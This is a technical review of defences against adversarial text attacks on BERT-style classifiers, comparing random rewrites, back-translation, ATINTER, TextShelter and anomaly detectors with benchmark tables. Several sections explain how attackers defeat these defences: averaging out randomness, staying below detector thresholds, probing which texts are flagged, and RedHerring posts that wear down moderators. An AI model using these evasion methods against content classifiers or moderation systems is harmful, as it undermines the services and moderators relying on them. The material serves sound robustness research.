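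This looks more like the version in a toolkit they link to, *TextFlint* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which offers such rewrites for testing how well language software copes with altered text. By default, TextFlint replaces 20% of the words, choosing the positions at random and taking the model's most probable word with the same part of speech. It guesses each word with all the other original words still visible, so no guess depends on the others. That may be why "drama" appears three times.

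Back-translation rewrites the whole text. In its version, the musical is "beautiful" and "spirited", and it "combines music, dance, singing and high drama in an exquisite way". Of the four rewrites, only this one changes the sentence structure.

Before any of these rewrites, a spelling checker corrects the text, using the surrounding words to choose between possible corrections.

### Why adverbs are safer than adjectives

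None of the randomization defences in this comparison inserts adjectives. Attacks that insert words don't add adjectives either. *AdvExpander* (2020), for example, adds adverb phrases, prepositional phrases, appositives (such as "my neighbour" in "Anna, my neighbour, sings") and whole clauses.

In a sentiment task, inserting a random adjective would be riskier than inserting an adverb because adjectives express so much of a reviewer's opinion. Adding "tedious" to "a musical from India", for example, turns a neutral description into a complaint. A list of neutral adjectives would help only partly, since many are neutral in one context and critical in another, such as "cold" applied to a drink or a performance. An adverb such as "newly" or "today" before a verb usually adds only a detail of time or manner.

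An adverb inserted in the wrong place can still affect a classifier's prediction. The attack in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (2017) inserts adverbs before influential adjectives to change the predicted sentiment. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by using neutral adverbs and placing them before verbs.

Insertions can also confuse people. In *BAE* (2020), three annotators judged the sentiment of original and attacked texts. They were less accurate, and found the texts less natural, when the attack had inserted words as well as replacing them. But that attack chose its insertions to mislead the classifier, so random neutral words should confuse readers less.

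### Results on stored adversarial texts

In the fixed-example test, Wang and colleagues rewrote each stored adversarial text once. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first figure in each pair is for a classifier trained only on original texts, and the second is for one also trained on rewritten texts.

| Rewrite | No attack (clean accuracy) | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | SCPN | Average of the four attacks |
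|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 19.8 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 71.8 | 34.9 |
| Synonyms | 90.5 / 91.8 | 68.5 / 69.6 | 59.6 / 60.4 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 81.8 / 82.3 | 61.3 / 61.7 |
| Adverbs | 89.5 / 91.5 | 68.8 / 70.5 | 54.9 / 55.6 | 43.7 / 50.6 | 82.8 / 83.4 | 62.6 / 65.0 |
| Masked-word guesses | 86.2 / 88.0 | 68.3 / 70.0 | 57.2 / 59.4 | 43.1 / 42.4 | 82.2 / 82.5 | 62.7 / 63.6 |
| Back-translation | 91.5 / 93.0 | 72.1 / 73.4 | 76.6 / 76.3 | 54.1 / 54.5 | 81.9 / 82.7 | 71.2 / 71.7 |

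Wang and colleagues conclude that a single rewrite invalidates over half of the adversarial texts. A rough check is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

(accuracy after rewriting − accuracy before) / (clean accuracy − accuracy before)

Synonyms recovered (61.3 − 34.9) / (92.6 − 34.9) ≈ 46% of the lost accuracy. Adverbs and masked-word guesses each recovered 48%, and back-translation recovered 63%. Rewriting also makes BERT mislabel some texts it would have labelled correctly, so the share of attacks undone is somewhat higher than these net figures, and the claim is about right on average. But synonyms recovered only 29% of the accuracy lost to BERT-Attack.

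Back-translation probably did best because it rewrites the whole sentence. By contrast, if an attacker has altered three words and the defender replaces a random quarter of the text, the defender has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of missing all three. Translation software also tends to choose common words, as Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *TextShelter*, so it often removes the rare synonyms that attacks introduce.

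Surprisingly, inserting an adverb worked better against BERT-Attack than substituting synonyms, even though it leaves all the attacker's words in place. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that adversarial texts lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can push them back across it.

### What the spelling checker contributes

Wang and colleagues don't report results for the spelling checker alone, but the DeepWordBug results suggest that it accounts for most of the defence's effect against misspellings. On stored texts, all four rewrites reached between 68% and 72%, although they change the text in very different ways. Swapping a quarter of the words or adding an adverb would leave most misspellings in place, so the spelling checker, which all four share, is the likely cause of these results.

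Back-translation showed the same pattern under live attack. It gave no protection against the two word-level attacks, but it raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 19.8% to 58.0%. That increase accounts for the whole improvement in its average accuracy under live attack, from 34.9% to 43.8%.

If a spelling checker always makes the same correction, a live attacker can keep trying misspellings until one gets through. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was 5 to 14 points lower in live attacks than on stored texts. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) describes a defence that instead makes random changes, including correcting spelling, swapping in synonyms and dropping words.

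### Results under live attack

In the live-attack test, the system rewrote every query before BERT classified it, so the attacker saw only scores for rewritten texts. The table has the same layout as the previous one.

| Rewrite | No attack (clean accuracy) | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | SCPN | Average of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 19.8 | 36.2 | 11.8 | 71.8 | 34.9 |
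| Synonyms | 90.5 / 91.8 | 63.6 / 63.8 | 74.5 / 77.2 | 68.5 / 69.6 | 80.8 / 81.8 | 71.9 / 73.1 |
| Adverbs | 89.5 / 91.5 | 59.5 / 55.0 | 71.0 / 52.5 | 61.0 / 38.5 | 79.5 / 78.0 | 67.8 / 56.0 |
| Masked-word guesses | 86.2 / 88.0 | 61.3 / 62.9 | 67.6 / 68.5 | 59.5 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 82.1 | 67.4 / 68.5 |
| Back-translation | 91.5 / 92.0 | 58.0 / 58.8 | 36.0 / 38.0 | 8.5 / 9.0 | 72.8 / 73.0 | 43.8 / 44.7 |

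The order has reversed, with synonyms moving from the lowest average on stored texts to the highest, and back-translation from first to last. Against BERT-Attack, back-translation seems to be worse than no defence, at 8.5% compared with 11.8%.

That last difference may be due to chance. Adverb insertion's scores under live attack are all multiples of 0.5, as are back-translation's against TextFooler and BERT-Attack. This suggests that these tests used only 200 texts. At that size, a score of 8.5% has a standard error of about two points. The gap between adverbs and masked-word guesses is also too small to be meaningful, but back-translation's drop is far too large to be a sampling error.

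Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that the search can also fool the translator, which is a second network, while the other three rewrites give the attacker unreliable scores.

### How random is each rewrite?

If unreliable scores protect the classifier, the rewriting methods with the most possible outcomes should gain the most from a live attack. The example review has 11 words that carry meaning. Synonym substitution that replaces three of them, with five synonyms for each, has 165 × 5³ = 20,625 possible versions. Masked-word guessing that replaces four of them with the model's top choice has 330. Adverb insertion would have 228, because the review has only one verb and the file name of the adverb list suggests that it has 228 entries.

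Back-translation probably gives only one rewrite of each sentence. According to TextFlint's documentation, its back-translation turns a sentence into at most one other sentence. If Wang and colleagues used a translator of this kind, their back-translation was not random, and the attacker got the same score every time for the same text.

The table compares these counts with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from stored texts to live attacks. The figures are for the classifier trained only on original texts.

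| Rewrite | Versions of the example | Change under TextFooler | Change under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | About 20,000 | +14.9 | +33.3 |
| Masked-word guesses | 330 | +10.4 | +16.4 |
| Adverbs | 228 | +16.1 | +17.3 |
| Back-translation | 1 | −40.6 | −45.6 |

The three random rewrites did much better under live attack than the fourth, which is probably not random. Among the random ones, the effect of the number of possible versions is less clear, since inserting an adverb worked as well as masked-word guesses despite having fewer possible outcomes.

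The lack of randomness could explain back-translation's failure by itself. Let B(x) be the back-translated text and F the classifier. If B always gives the same output for the same input, F(B(x)) is just another classifier with steady scores, and TextFooler can search for a text that fools it in the usual way. The attacker doesn't have to make the translator produce a bad translation, only to find substitutes whose effect remains after translation. (Some attackers design their texts to survive translation, but these ordinary attacks succeeded without that.)

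A fair test would make the translator random too, for example by choosing a different intermediate language for each query. If live accuracy then rose to match the other rewrites, the lack of randomness would be the main cause of the earlier gap. Wang and colleagues did not try this.

Other results also fit the idea that noise misleads word-level attacks. SCPN rewrites whole sentences without ranking words, and the random rewrites did not help against it in live attacks. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) describes AdvFooler, a defence that adds randomness to the classifier's internal representations rather than to the text. It performed competitively with existing defences and needs no retraining or additional network.

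Some doubt remains about how much of the live improvement is real. An attack on a random defence can stop after a single random draw that happens to produce a wrong label, as the tests of Sample Shielding suggested, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they scored the attack's last query or classified the finished text again.

### The cost for normal texts

Back-translation lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, synonyms by 2.1, inserted adverbs by 3.1 and masked-word guesses by 6.4. Masked-word guesses lowered it most because a masked language model chooses words that fit the context, even if they change the meaning. For example, it could replace "gorgeous" in a film review with "boring", which is just as grammatical.

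*Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey of ways to create extra training texts, uses "safety" to mean the probability that a change preserves the correct label. Safer changes don't always make better training data. In one set of experiments it cites, randomly deleting and reordering words improved classifiers more than inserting words or swapping in synonyms. Unsafe changes matter more when a system rewrites incoming texts than when it creates training texts, because any change in meaning can give a user a wrong answer.

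Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2022) tried to improve masked-word guesses with LMAg, a defence that masks words at random but uses the classifier's gradients to favour those with the most influence on the prediction. It raised accuracy by 51.5% and 17.3% in two attack set-ups. Favouring influential words makes LMAg more likely to replace the attacker's words, but it is risky in normal text, where the most influential words are often the ones that carry the opinion.

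Training BERT on rewritten texts recovered part of the lost clean accuracy, raising it to 91.8% for synonyms, 91.5% for adverbs and 88.0% for masked-word guesses. For back-translation, Wang and colleagues report 93.0% in one table and 92.0% in the other for what should be the same measurement, so it isn't clear whether the trained system beat the undefended model's 92.6%.

### Why did training hurt adverb insertion?

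Training on rewritten texts raised average accuracy under live attack by about one point for synonyms, masked-word guesses and back-translation. With adverb insertion, it lowered the average from 67.8% to 56.0%, including falls of 18.5 points under TextFooler and 22.5 under BERT-Attack. Each test used only 200 texts, but both falls are roughly four times the standard error or more, so chance is unlikely to explain them. On stored texts, the same training had raised accuracy with adverb insertion by 2.4 points.

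Wang and colleagues don't discuss the fall. The trained classifier may have learned to ignore neutral adverbs. Its scores would then barely change from one random adverb to the next, and the attacker would get reliable feedback again. Under TextFooler, the trained system's live accuracy of 52.5% is close to its 55.6% on stored texts, as we would expect if noisy scores no longer helped.

A classifier trained on random synonyms would also give steadier scores, but it would gain some protection against attacks, because attackers swap synonyms too. Learning to ignore an inserted word such as "newly" does not protect a classifier when an attacker replaces "comedy" with "mockery". Sending the same text many times to both versions of the classifier and comparing how much the scores vary would test this explanation.

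### ATINTER: learning to reverse the attack

ATINTER, the T5 rewriter of Gupta and colleagues, replaces the random rewrite with a trained one. If TextFooler's successive substitutions turn a training text x into x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, the rewriter T learns to satisfy

T(xᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k, and T(x) = x

An attack with three substitutions therefore gives three examples of damaged text to repair and one of normal text to leave alone. The intermediate versions matter because each one has already lowered the correct label's score. Leaving normal text alone protects clean accuracy, which changed by no more than half a point on any of the four datasets.

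Besides TextFooler, Gupta and colleagues ran four live attacks that ATINTER had not seen in training, again with no limit on queries. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, first against plain BERT and then against BERT with ATINTER.

| Attack | MR | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 18.7 → 26.4 | 13.4 → 22.9 | 2.4 → 10.9 | 43.2 → 63.9 |
| BAE | 38.4 → 38.6 | 33.9 → 34.2 | 19.3 → 20.4 | 84.8 → 87.3 |
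| TextBugger | 37.3 → 45.7 | 31.3 → 40.5 | 4.2 → 9.7 | 47.7 → 63.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 22.3 → 32.5 | 18.6 → 25.3 | 4.2 → 9.5 | 38.9 → 49.7 |

ATINTER gives some protection against misspellings even though it was trained only on word substitutions. It does almost nothing against BAE, whose substitutes come from a masked language model. Most attacks still succeed on every dataset except AG News.

Larger rewriters stop many more attacks. On SST-2, the average share of failed attacks was 20.4% without a defence, 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter T5 rewriter, 29.4% with the standard 220-million version, 37.8% with 770 million and 45.9% with 3 billion. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% throughout. The largest version is about 27 times the size of the BERT it protects.

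One rewriter can also protect several classifiers. The version trained to protect BERT on SST-2 raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%. Though trained on film reviews, it also helped on news, where the share rose from 18.2% to 30.8%. In one news item, it changed "bushmeat barter" back to "bushmeat trade". On MNLI, the share rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%.

ATINTER makes no random changes, so its modest success under live attack suggests that a second network can help without randomness if it has learned to reverse the attacker's edits. Gupta and colleagues expect ATINTER to be hard to attack, partly because the attacker never sees T5's output scores. But Wang and colleagues' attackers succeeded using the classifier's scores, without seeing the translator's. Gupta and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the rewriter, and they advise users to check for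 this weakness.

ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that only retrains the classifier.

### TextShelter: repairing letters before translating

TextShelter, a 2025 defence by Chang and colleagues, combines back-translation with two repairs for damaged letters. It works in three steps and doesn't change or retrain the classifier.

1. It replaces look-alike characters with ordinary ones. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but has a different computer code, so a classifier may not recognize the word. TextShelter checks each character's code against a list of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, and looks up any others in a dictionary of look-alikes.
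2. A neural network corrects the spelling. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so "Artsit" and "Artist" look identical to it. It also uses the context to choose the right word.
3. A translator turns the text into Chinese and back into English.

Chang and colleagues tested the steps separately on SST-2, using an LSTM as the victim classifier and texts with both misspellings and synonym substitutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

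| Steps used | Clean texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 39.7 |
| Look-alike reversal | 83.2 | 40.1 |
| Spelling correction | 80.5 | 49.9 |
| Back-translation | 84.0 | 59.4 |
| Spelling correction and back-translation | 81.7 | 73.4 |
| All three | 81.7 | 75.2 |

Spelling correction adds 10.2 points by itself and back-translation adds 19.7, but together they add 33.7. The translator probably works better on real words, which is why Chang and colleagues run it last. Spelling correction also accounts for the loss on clean texts, since it sometimes changes words that were already correct. A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help, because the corrector may then turn common words into rare ones. Results levelled off once the dictionary reached about 20,000 words.

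With BERT on AG News, TextShelter raised accuracy by 40.2 points against synonym substitutions and 28.9 against mixed attacks. RanMASK gained only about 14 points against each in the same comparison, but its clean accuracy there was just 39.9%. Zeng and colleagues had measured 91.1% on this dataset when masking the same share of words. They had trained the classifier on masked texts, a step the comparison may have left out.

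The choice of intermediate language made little difference. Against mixed attacks on an older type of network, accuracy on AG News was 58.9% with back-translation through Italian, 57.2% through Chinese and 55.4% through Japanese. Chang and colleagues attribute this order to Italian being more closely related to English, but with 1,000 texts, the gap between Italian and Chinese could easily be due to chance.

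These tests all used fixed examples, the setting in which back-translation also did best for Wang and colleagues. Chang and colleagues argue that synonym substitutions hardly affect a translation and that the earlier steps remove the misspellings that would affect it. That may hold for texts made to fool an undefended classifier, but a live attacker can keep searching until a substitution survives the translation. None of TextShelter's three steps is deliberately random, so the defence could lose much of its benefit against word-level attacks in a live test, as back-translation did.

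## The combined defence and attackers who know about it

Wang and colleagues' full defence combines the general detector with random synonym substitution, the rewriting method that had worked best under live attack. Like ADFAR, it rewrites only the texts its detector flags. It processes a new text x in three steps.

1. The detector, a separate BERT, computes the degree of anomaly of x.
2. If the degree is above 0.5, the system corrects the spelling of x and replaces a random 25% of its words with WordNet synonyms. Otherwise x stays as it is.
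3. The victim classifier labels the result.

Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on the original training texts and randomly rewritten copies of them. They trained only the detector on attacked texts. ADFAR's classifier, by contrast, was also trained on TextFooler's output.

The separate detector slows the system on normal traffic. Every text needs two runs of BERT, one for each network, whereas ADFAR needs a second run only for flagged texts.

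### Seven attacks on the full system

In the main test, the attacker queried the whole system and saw its final scores. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with the defence, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | In the detector's training data | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 86.2 → 86.4 | 92.6 → 92.4 | 92.4 → 92.3 | 84.0 → 82.7 |
| DeepWordBug | Yes | 15.3 → 56.3 | 19.8 → 61.7 | 23.6 → 80.5 | 18.7 → 69.3 |
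| TextBugger | No | 19.7 → 60.1 | 30.6 → 67.7 | 12.5 → 77.4 | 14.4 → 63.7 |
| TextFooler | Yes | 16.9 → 66.2 | 36.2 → 72.3 | 12.4 → 89.2 | 11.3 → 68.1 |
| BERT-Attack | Yes | 13.2 → 60.5 | 11.8 → 65.1 | 11.6 → 85.4 | 9.5 → 66.5 |
| Alzantot | No | 22.3 → 68.4 | 43.2 → 73.2 | 14.1 → 82.7 | 20.2 → 64.9 |
| SCPN | Yes | 67.2 → 73.9 | 71.8 → 81.8 | – | 66.9 → 75.1 |
| GAN | No | 72.9 → 79.0 | 79.1 → 85.4 | – | 70.6 → 77.6 |

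Under TextFooler, these results are close to ADFAR's, so the general detector mainly adds protection against a wider range of attacks. The system resists the three attacks that were not in the detector's training data about as well as the four that were. Clean accuracy falls by 1.3 points on MNLI and hardly changes on the other datasets.

Long reviews are the easiest to protect. TextFooler lowers the defended system's accuracy by 3.1 points on IMDB and 20.2 points on MR. A 215-word review usually contains plenty of evidence of the writer's opinion, so replacing a quarter of the words rarely hides that opinion.

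The weakest result was 56.3% on MR under DeepWordBug, even though the detector caught 98.1% of that attack's stored texts. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from texts that the system flagged and rewrote but still mislabelled. When DeepWordBug had to avoid detection, it made BERT mislabel only 8.9% of the MR reviews that BERT had originally labelled correctly. That would lower accuracy by about 8 points, but the defended system lost 30. In a 20-word review, one misspelling can hide the word that expresses the opinion, and replacing other words with random synonyms doesn't restore it. A better spelling corrector would probably help more here than a better detector.

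### What the detector costs in protection

On SST-2, Wang and colleagues also tested the same rewrite and the same kind of training without the detector, so the system rewrote every text.

| System | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every text rewritten | 91.8 | 63.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 | 81.8 |
| Only flagged texts rewritten | 92.4 | 61.7 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 81.8 |

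The detector raises accuracy on clean texts by 0.6 points and lowers accuracy under TextFooler by 4.9 points. By the same calculation as for ADFAR, it improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up less than 0.6 / (0.6 + 4.9) ≈ 11% of the texts. That limit is uncertain, since 0.6 points is about 11 texts in a test set of 1,800.

In their companion paper, Wang and colleagues describe a variant that rewrites each flagged text in three ways instead of using a single synonym rewrite. The system picks the three at random from six methods: synonym substitution, adverb insertion, masked-word guessing, back-translation, changing the tense of verbs, and switching between full forms and contractions (such as "do not" and "don't"). It then classifies the three results and averages the probabilities.

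Under TextFooler, the variant's accuracy was 66.8% on MR, 73.3% on SST-2, 90.3% on IMDB and 69.2% on MNLI. This was only 0.6 to 1.1 points better than with synonyms alone, and the variant had the advantage of detectors trained for each attack. Its clean accuracy was also better, matching or slightly exceeding the undefended classifier's on all four datasets. Training takes more computation because the classifier is trained on texts rewritten in all six ways. Skipping that training lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

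Wang and colleagues also tried this variant without its detector, which raised robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 3. They kept the detector to protect clean accuracy, which is also why ADFAR has one.

### Averaging out the random rewrites

An attacker who knows that the system rewrites texts at random can try to average the randomness away. Wang and colleagues tested this by adapting expectation over transformation, the technique that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied to randomized image classifiers. For every candidate text x, their attacker makes five random rewrites t₁(x) to t₅(x), submits them all, and replaces the usual score with

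(1/5) × [f(t₁(x)) + … + f(t₅(x))]

The rest of the attack stayed the same. The change lowered robust accuracy by between 1.9 points (TextFooler on IMDB) and 7.4 points (BERT-Attack on MR), much less than the damage averaging did to image defences.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. First, an image attacker can adjust pixels in arbitrarily small steps, whereas a text attacker has a finite number of synonym combinations. Second, image attacks usually follow a gradient, but most text attacks try one combination after another. Third, randomization makes the gradient noisy in images, but averaging recovers the right direction. In text, they argue, averaging can only filter out adversarial texts that stop working after a rewrite, and there may be too few that still work to find with a limited number of queries.

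The second and third reasons seem overstated. TextFooler doesn't use gradients, but it ranks words by how much the score drops when it deletes them, and averaging improves its estimates of those drops just as it improves estimates of a gradient. The benefit depends on how many rewrites the attacker averages over, and averaging five scores still leaves 1/√5 ≈ 45% of the noise.

As an invented example, suppose that one substitute lowers the correct label's score by 0.05 more than another, and that random rewriting gives each score a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14, so the attacker picks the better substitute about 64% of the time if the noise is roughly Gaussian. Averaging five scores for each substitute raises this to 79%, and averaging fifty raises it to 99%.

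The test also averages over rewrites of every candidate, although the system rewrites only the texts its detector flags. For an unflagged text, the attacker would get a better estimate by submitting the text itself. Wang and colleagues don't say what happened when the detector flagged one of the attacker's own rewrites. If the system then rewrote it again, the attacker was averaging over texts that had been through two rounds of synonym replacement, which would usually be further from the original than anything the defence would produce by itself.

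### How many queries averaging needs

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* contains a more informative test of averaging, with two different query limits. Its defence, AdvFooler, adds Gaussian noise to the vectors inside the classifier. If I is a word's importance without the defence, the attacker measures approximately

I′ = I + g · v₁ − g̃ · v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are independent noise vectors with variance ν in each direction. The vectors g and g̃ are the gradients of the correct label's score at the noisy layer, for the full text and for the text with the word removed. The average of I′ is I, and its variance is ν(‖g‖² + ‖g̃‖²). (The paper's theorem leaves out the squares, apparently by mistake.) A patient attacker can therefore average enough measurements to recover the true ranking of the words.

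The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. The normal limit was 50 queries for each word in the text.

| Setting | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.2 | 36.8 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1 | 50.1 | 42.4 | 49.1 |
| AdvFooler, averaging, normal limit | 72.2 | 70.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the limit | 40.5 | 41.0 | 38.6 | 41.2 |

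(The figure of 49.1% comes from the main results. The table of averaging attacks gives 40.7% instead, which is the BERT-Attack result and was probably copied by mistake.)

With the normal query limit, averaging makes the attack much weaker, because the attacker uses several queries for each comparison and runs out before finding an adversarial text. With ten times as many queries, averaging removes most of AdvFooler's protection on AG News, leaving accuracy only 4 to 5 points above that of undefended BERT. On IMDB, accuracy remains about 29 points above that of undefended BERT.

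AdvFooler concludes that averaging is impractical, which is probably true for an attacker who has to query a public website. For a 44-word news item, ten times the normal query limit is 22,000 queries, and a service could easily notice so many near-copies. An attacker with a private copy of the system has no such limit.

An attacker with a private copy can also take the simpler approach of ignoring the noise and attacking the plain classifier. AdvFooler tested this with HotFlip, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients. On AG News, the noisy classifier's accuracy was 60.8% when HotFlip attacked it directly and 48.3% on texts HotFlip had made against the plain classifier. Undefended BERT scored 37.7%. The order was the same on IMDB, at 84.4%, 77.3% and 59.3%. Sample Shielding had also found that attackers did better when they ignored the random step than when they attacked with it in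 place.

### Avoiding the rewrite altogether

Against the combined defence, an attacker may not need to deal with the random rewrites at all. If F is the classifier and the degree of anomaly of x is below 0.5, then

system(x) = F(x)

because the system leaves the text alone. Any text that fools the classifier and stays below the threshold therefore fools the whole system, and the attacker gets steady scores throughout the search.

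Wang and colleagues had already run this kind of attack when they measured success rates under a limit on the degree of anomaly. They didn't apply the results to the combined defence, but their figures allow an estimate:

robust accuracy ≈ clean accuracy × (1 − success rate below the threshold)

For TextFooler on MR, this gives 86.2% × (1 − 0.398) ≈ 51.9%. The same formula reproduces the published accuracies for undefended BERT when the ordinary success rates are used instead of the limited ones.

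The table compares this estimate with the measured results for the ordinary and averaging attacks. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, averaging | TextFooler, avoiding detection (estimate) | BERT-Attack, ordinary | BERT-Attack, averaging | BERT-Attack, avoiding detection (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 66.2 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 60.5 | 53.1 | 72.9 |
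| SST-2 | 72.3 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 65.1 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| IMDB | 89.2 | 87.3 | 53.7 | 85.4 | 82.6 | 75.6 |
| MNLI | 68.1 | 63.4 | 45.9 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 66.8 |

On every dataset, avoiding the detector works better for TextFooler than averaging does. The difference is largest on IMDB, where robust accuracy falls from 89.2% to about 54%. The rewrites protect long reviews very well, so avoiding the rewrites helps an attacker most there. Long reviews also give the attacker more words to choose from when looking for inconspicuous changes.

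BERT-Attack clearly benefits from avoiding detection only on IMDB. On MR and SST-2, it does much better when the system flags its texts and some survive the rewrite. DeepWordBug would benefit on IMDB, with an estimated 66% compared with a measured 80.5%, and on MNLI, with an estimated 56% compared with a measured 69.3%.

Estimates for TextFooler based on the companion paper's detectors are similar, at 52% to 64%, while the variant that averages three rewrites had measured accuracies of 66.8% to 90.3%.

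These estimates could be somewhat too low, because Wang and colleagues ran the limited attack on a BERT with ordinary training, while the classifier in the combined defence was also trained on texts with random synonyms. That may make it harder to fool, but probably not by much, since the extra training added only 2.7 points under TextFooler when the system rewrote every SST-2 text.

These figures could also be too high, because an attacker can try both routes for each text and use whichever works. On MR and SST-2, the limited search also missed some texts that evade detection, since BERT-Attack found fewer of them with it than the ordinary attack produces by accident.

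An attacker also needs to know which texts the detector flags. The combined defence reveals this if it reports scores. A flagged text gets a new random rewrite each time, so its score changes from one submission to the next, while an unflagged text always gets the same score. An attacker could usually tell which kind a text is by submitting it twice. A service could prevent this by using a secret key to derive the random choices from the text, so that identical texts always get identical rewrites. The attacker could still download a similar detector or train one, because the attacks that produced the detector's training data are all public.

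*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues that researchers should assume attackers know how a detector works. It bases this on Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its whole design is public. By that standard, 46% to 59% is a fairer summary of the combined defence under TextFooler than the published 66% to 89%. This is still far better than undefended BERT's 11% to 36%. Many detectors have no comparable figure. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested RTD-Guard in 2026 only on stored texts.

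### Texts written to cause false alarms

Attackers can also exploit a detector by setting it off deliberately. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website that uses a classifier to screen posts and a detector to catch tampering, with a human moderator checking every post the detector flags. The attacker submits posts that the detector flags but the classifier labels correctly. The moderator sees repeated false alarms, and the website's operators eventually stop trusting the detector or switch it off, after which ordinary attacks can go through unchecked.

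RedHerring, the attack that Rusert built for this purpose, adds words and leaves the existing ones in place. It works as follows.

1. It removes each word in turn to find out which ones matter most to the classifier.
2. Next to the most important word, it inserts a gap and asks a masked language model for words that would fit.
3. It keeps the first suggestion that makes the detector raise an alarm without changing the classifier's label.
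4. If no suggestion does this, it keeps the one that moves the detector's score furthest and goes on to the next word.

Adding one word to a favourable review of *Stuart Little 2* set off the WDR detector. The review praised the film's sweetness as "largely without stickiness", and the edit changed this to "largely without any stickiness". The classifier remained 91% confident that the review was positive.

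Rusert tested the detectors WDR, UAPAD and the word-frequency method on AG News, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes (another name for MR) and SST-2. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the text's internal representation and flags the text if the label changes. Detection accuracy, here the share of texts the detector accepts as normal, fell by an average of 38.7 points for WDR, 39.0 for UAPAD and 62.3 for the word-frequency method. The classifiers' own accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points, because RedHerring rejects any word that would cause a mistake and sometimes adds one that corrects a mistake.

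Short texts were the most vulnerable. With BERT as the classifier on Rotten Tomatoes, WDR accepted only 16.3% of the texts after the attack. But it had accepted only 66.5% of the unaltered texts, so a moderator might have stopped trusting it even without an attack.

Rusert counts these alarms as errors, although an attacker did alter the texts. Whether they are false alarms depends on whether the detector is meant to find all altered texts or only those that fool the classifier. A small study suggests that people lean towards the second view. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's output, and decided whether an attack had taken place. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of the texts that PWWS had altered and 87% of the normal ones. Each group had only 40 texts, and the annotators often disagreed with one another.

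### A confidence check, and what it lets through

Rusert proposes ignoring an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a threshold C. This confidence is usually low after ordinary attacks but tends to be high after RedHerring. With C at about 0.9 on AG News, the word-frequency method's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its detection rate for PWWS fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

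The confidence check opens another gap, because it would cancel correct alarms for texts like those of Yoo and colleagues, in which the attacker had pushed the wrong label's probability above 90%. An attacker who knew about the check would need a few more substitutions per text to get past it. Rusert tested the check only on PWWS attacks that stop as soon as the label changes.

Training the detector on RedHerring texts improved its accuracy only slightly. Rusert retrained WDR this way for three classifiers and attacked it again on Rotten Tomatoes. WDR's accuracy rose from 3–11% to 12–16%.

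### The cost of a flag

False alarms take up time when a person has to review them. Suppose an attacker posts 1,000 RedHerring news items to a site that uses the word-frequency method. Based on Rusert's averages for AG News, the detector would flag about 651 of them, compared with 167 if they were unaltered. At one minute each, the extra 484 reviews would take a moderator about eight hours.

In the combined defence, a flag leads only to a rewrite. Rewriting every normal SST-2 text lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the classifier had trained on rewritten texts, and by 2.1 points when it hadn't. At those rates, 484 unnecessary rewrites would produce about 4 to 10 extra wrong labels. The true number could be higher, because the figures come from different datasets and RedHerring places its words next to the words that matter most. Rusert has not tried the attack on the general detector, and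 he leaves detectors that use randomness to future work. But the attacker mainly wants to wear out a moderator's patience, and that aim has no obvious equivalent when nobody reads the flagged texts.

The comparison reverses when the detector is right to flag a text. A moderator who reads an altered review can usually tell whether it is favourable. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the original label to 85.9% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered. The combined defence reached 66.2% on MR under the same attack. A service could use both methods by rewriting every flagged text and sending a moderator only those whose label changes. RedHerring texts would rarely reach the moderator, since the classifier already labels them correctly and most rewrites would not change that label.

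### Adversarial texts that survive translation

One attack specifically targets back-translation, one of the six rewrites in the companion paper's variant. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) first confirmed that back-translation works well against adversarial texts generated beforehand. They ran six attacks on BERT with film reviews from MR, then translated the results into Spanish, German and French and back into English. On average, more than 66% of the adversarial texts stopped working after translation through at least one of the three languages. This happened most often with TextFooler's texts and least often with BAE's.

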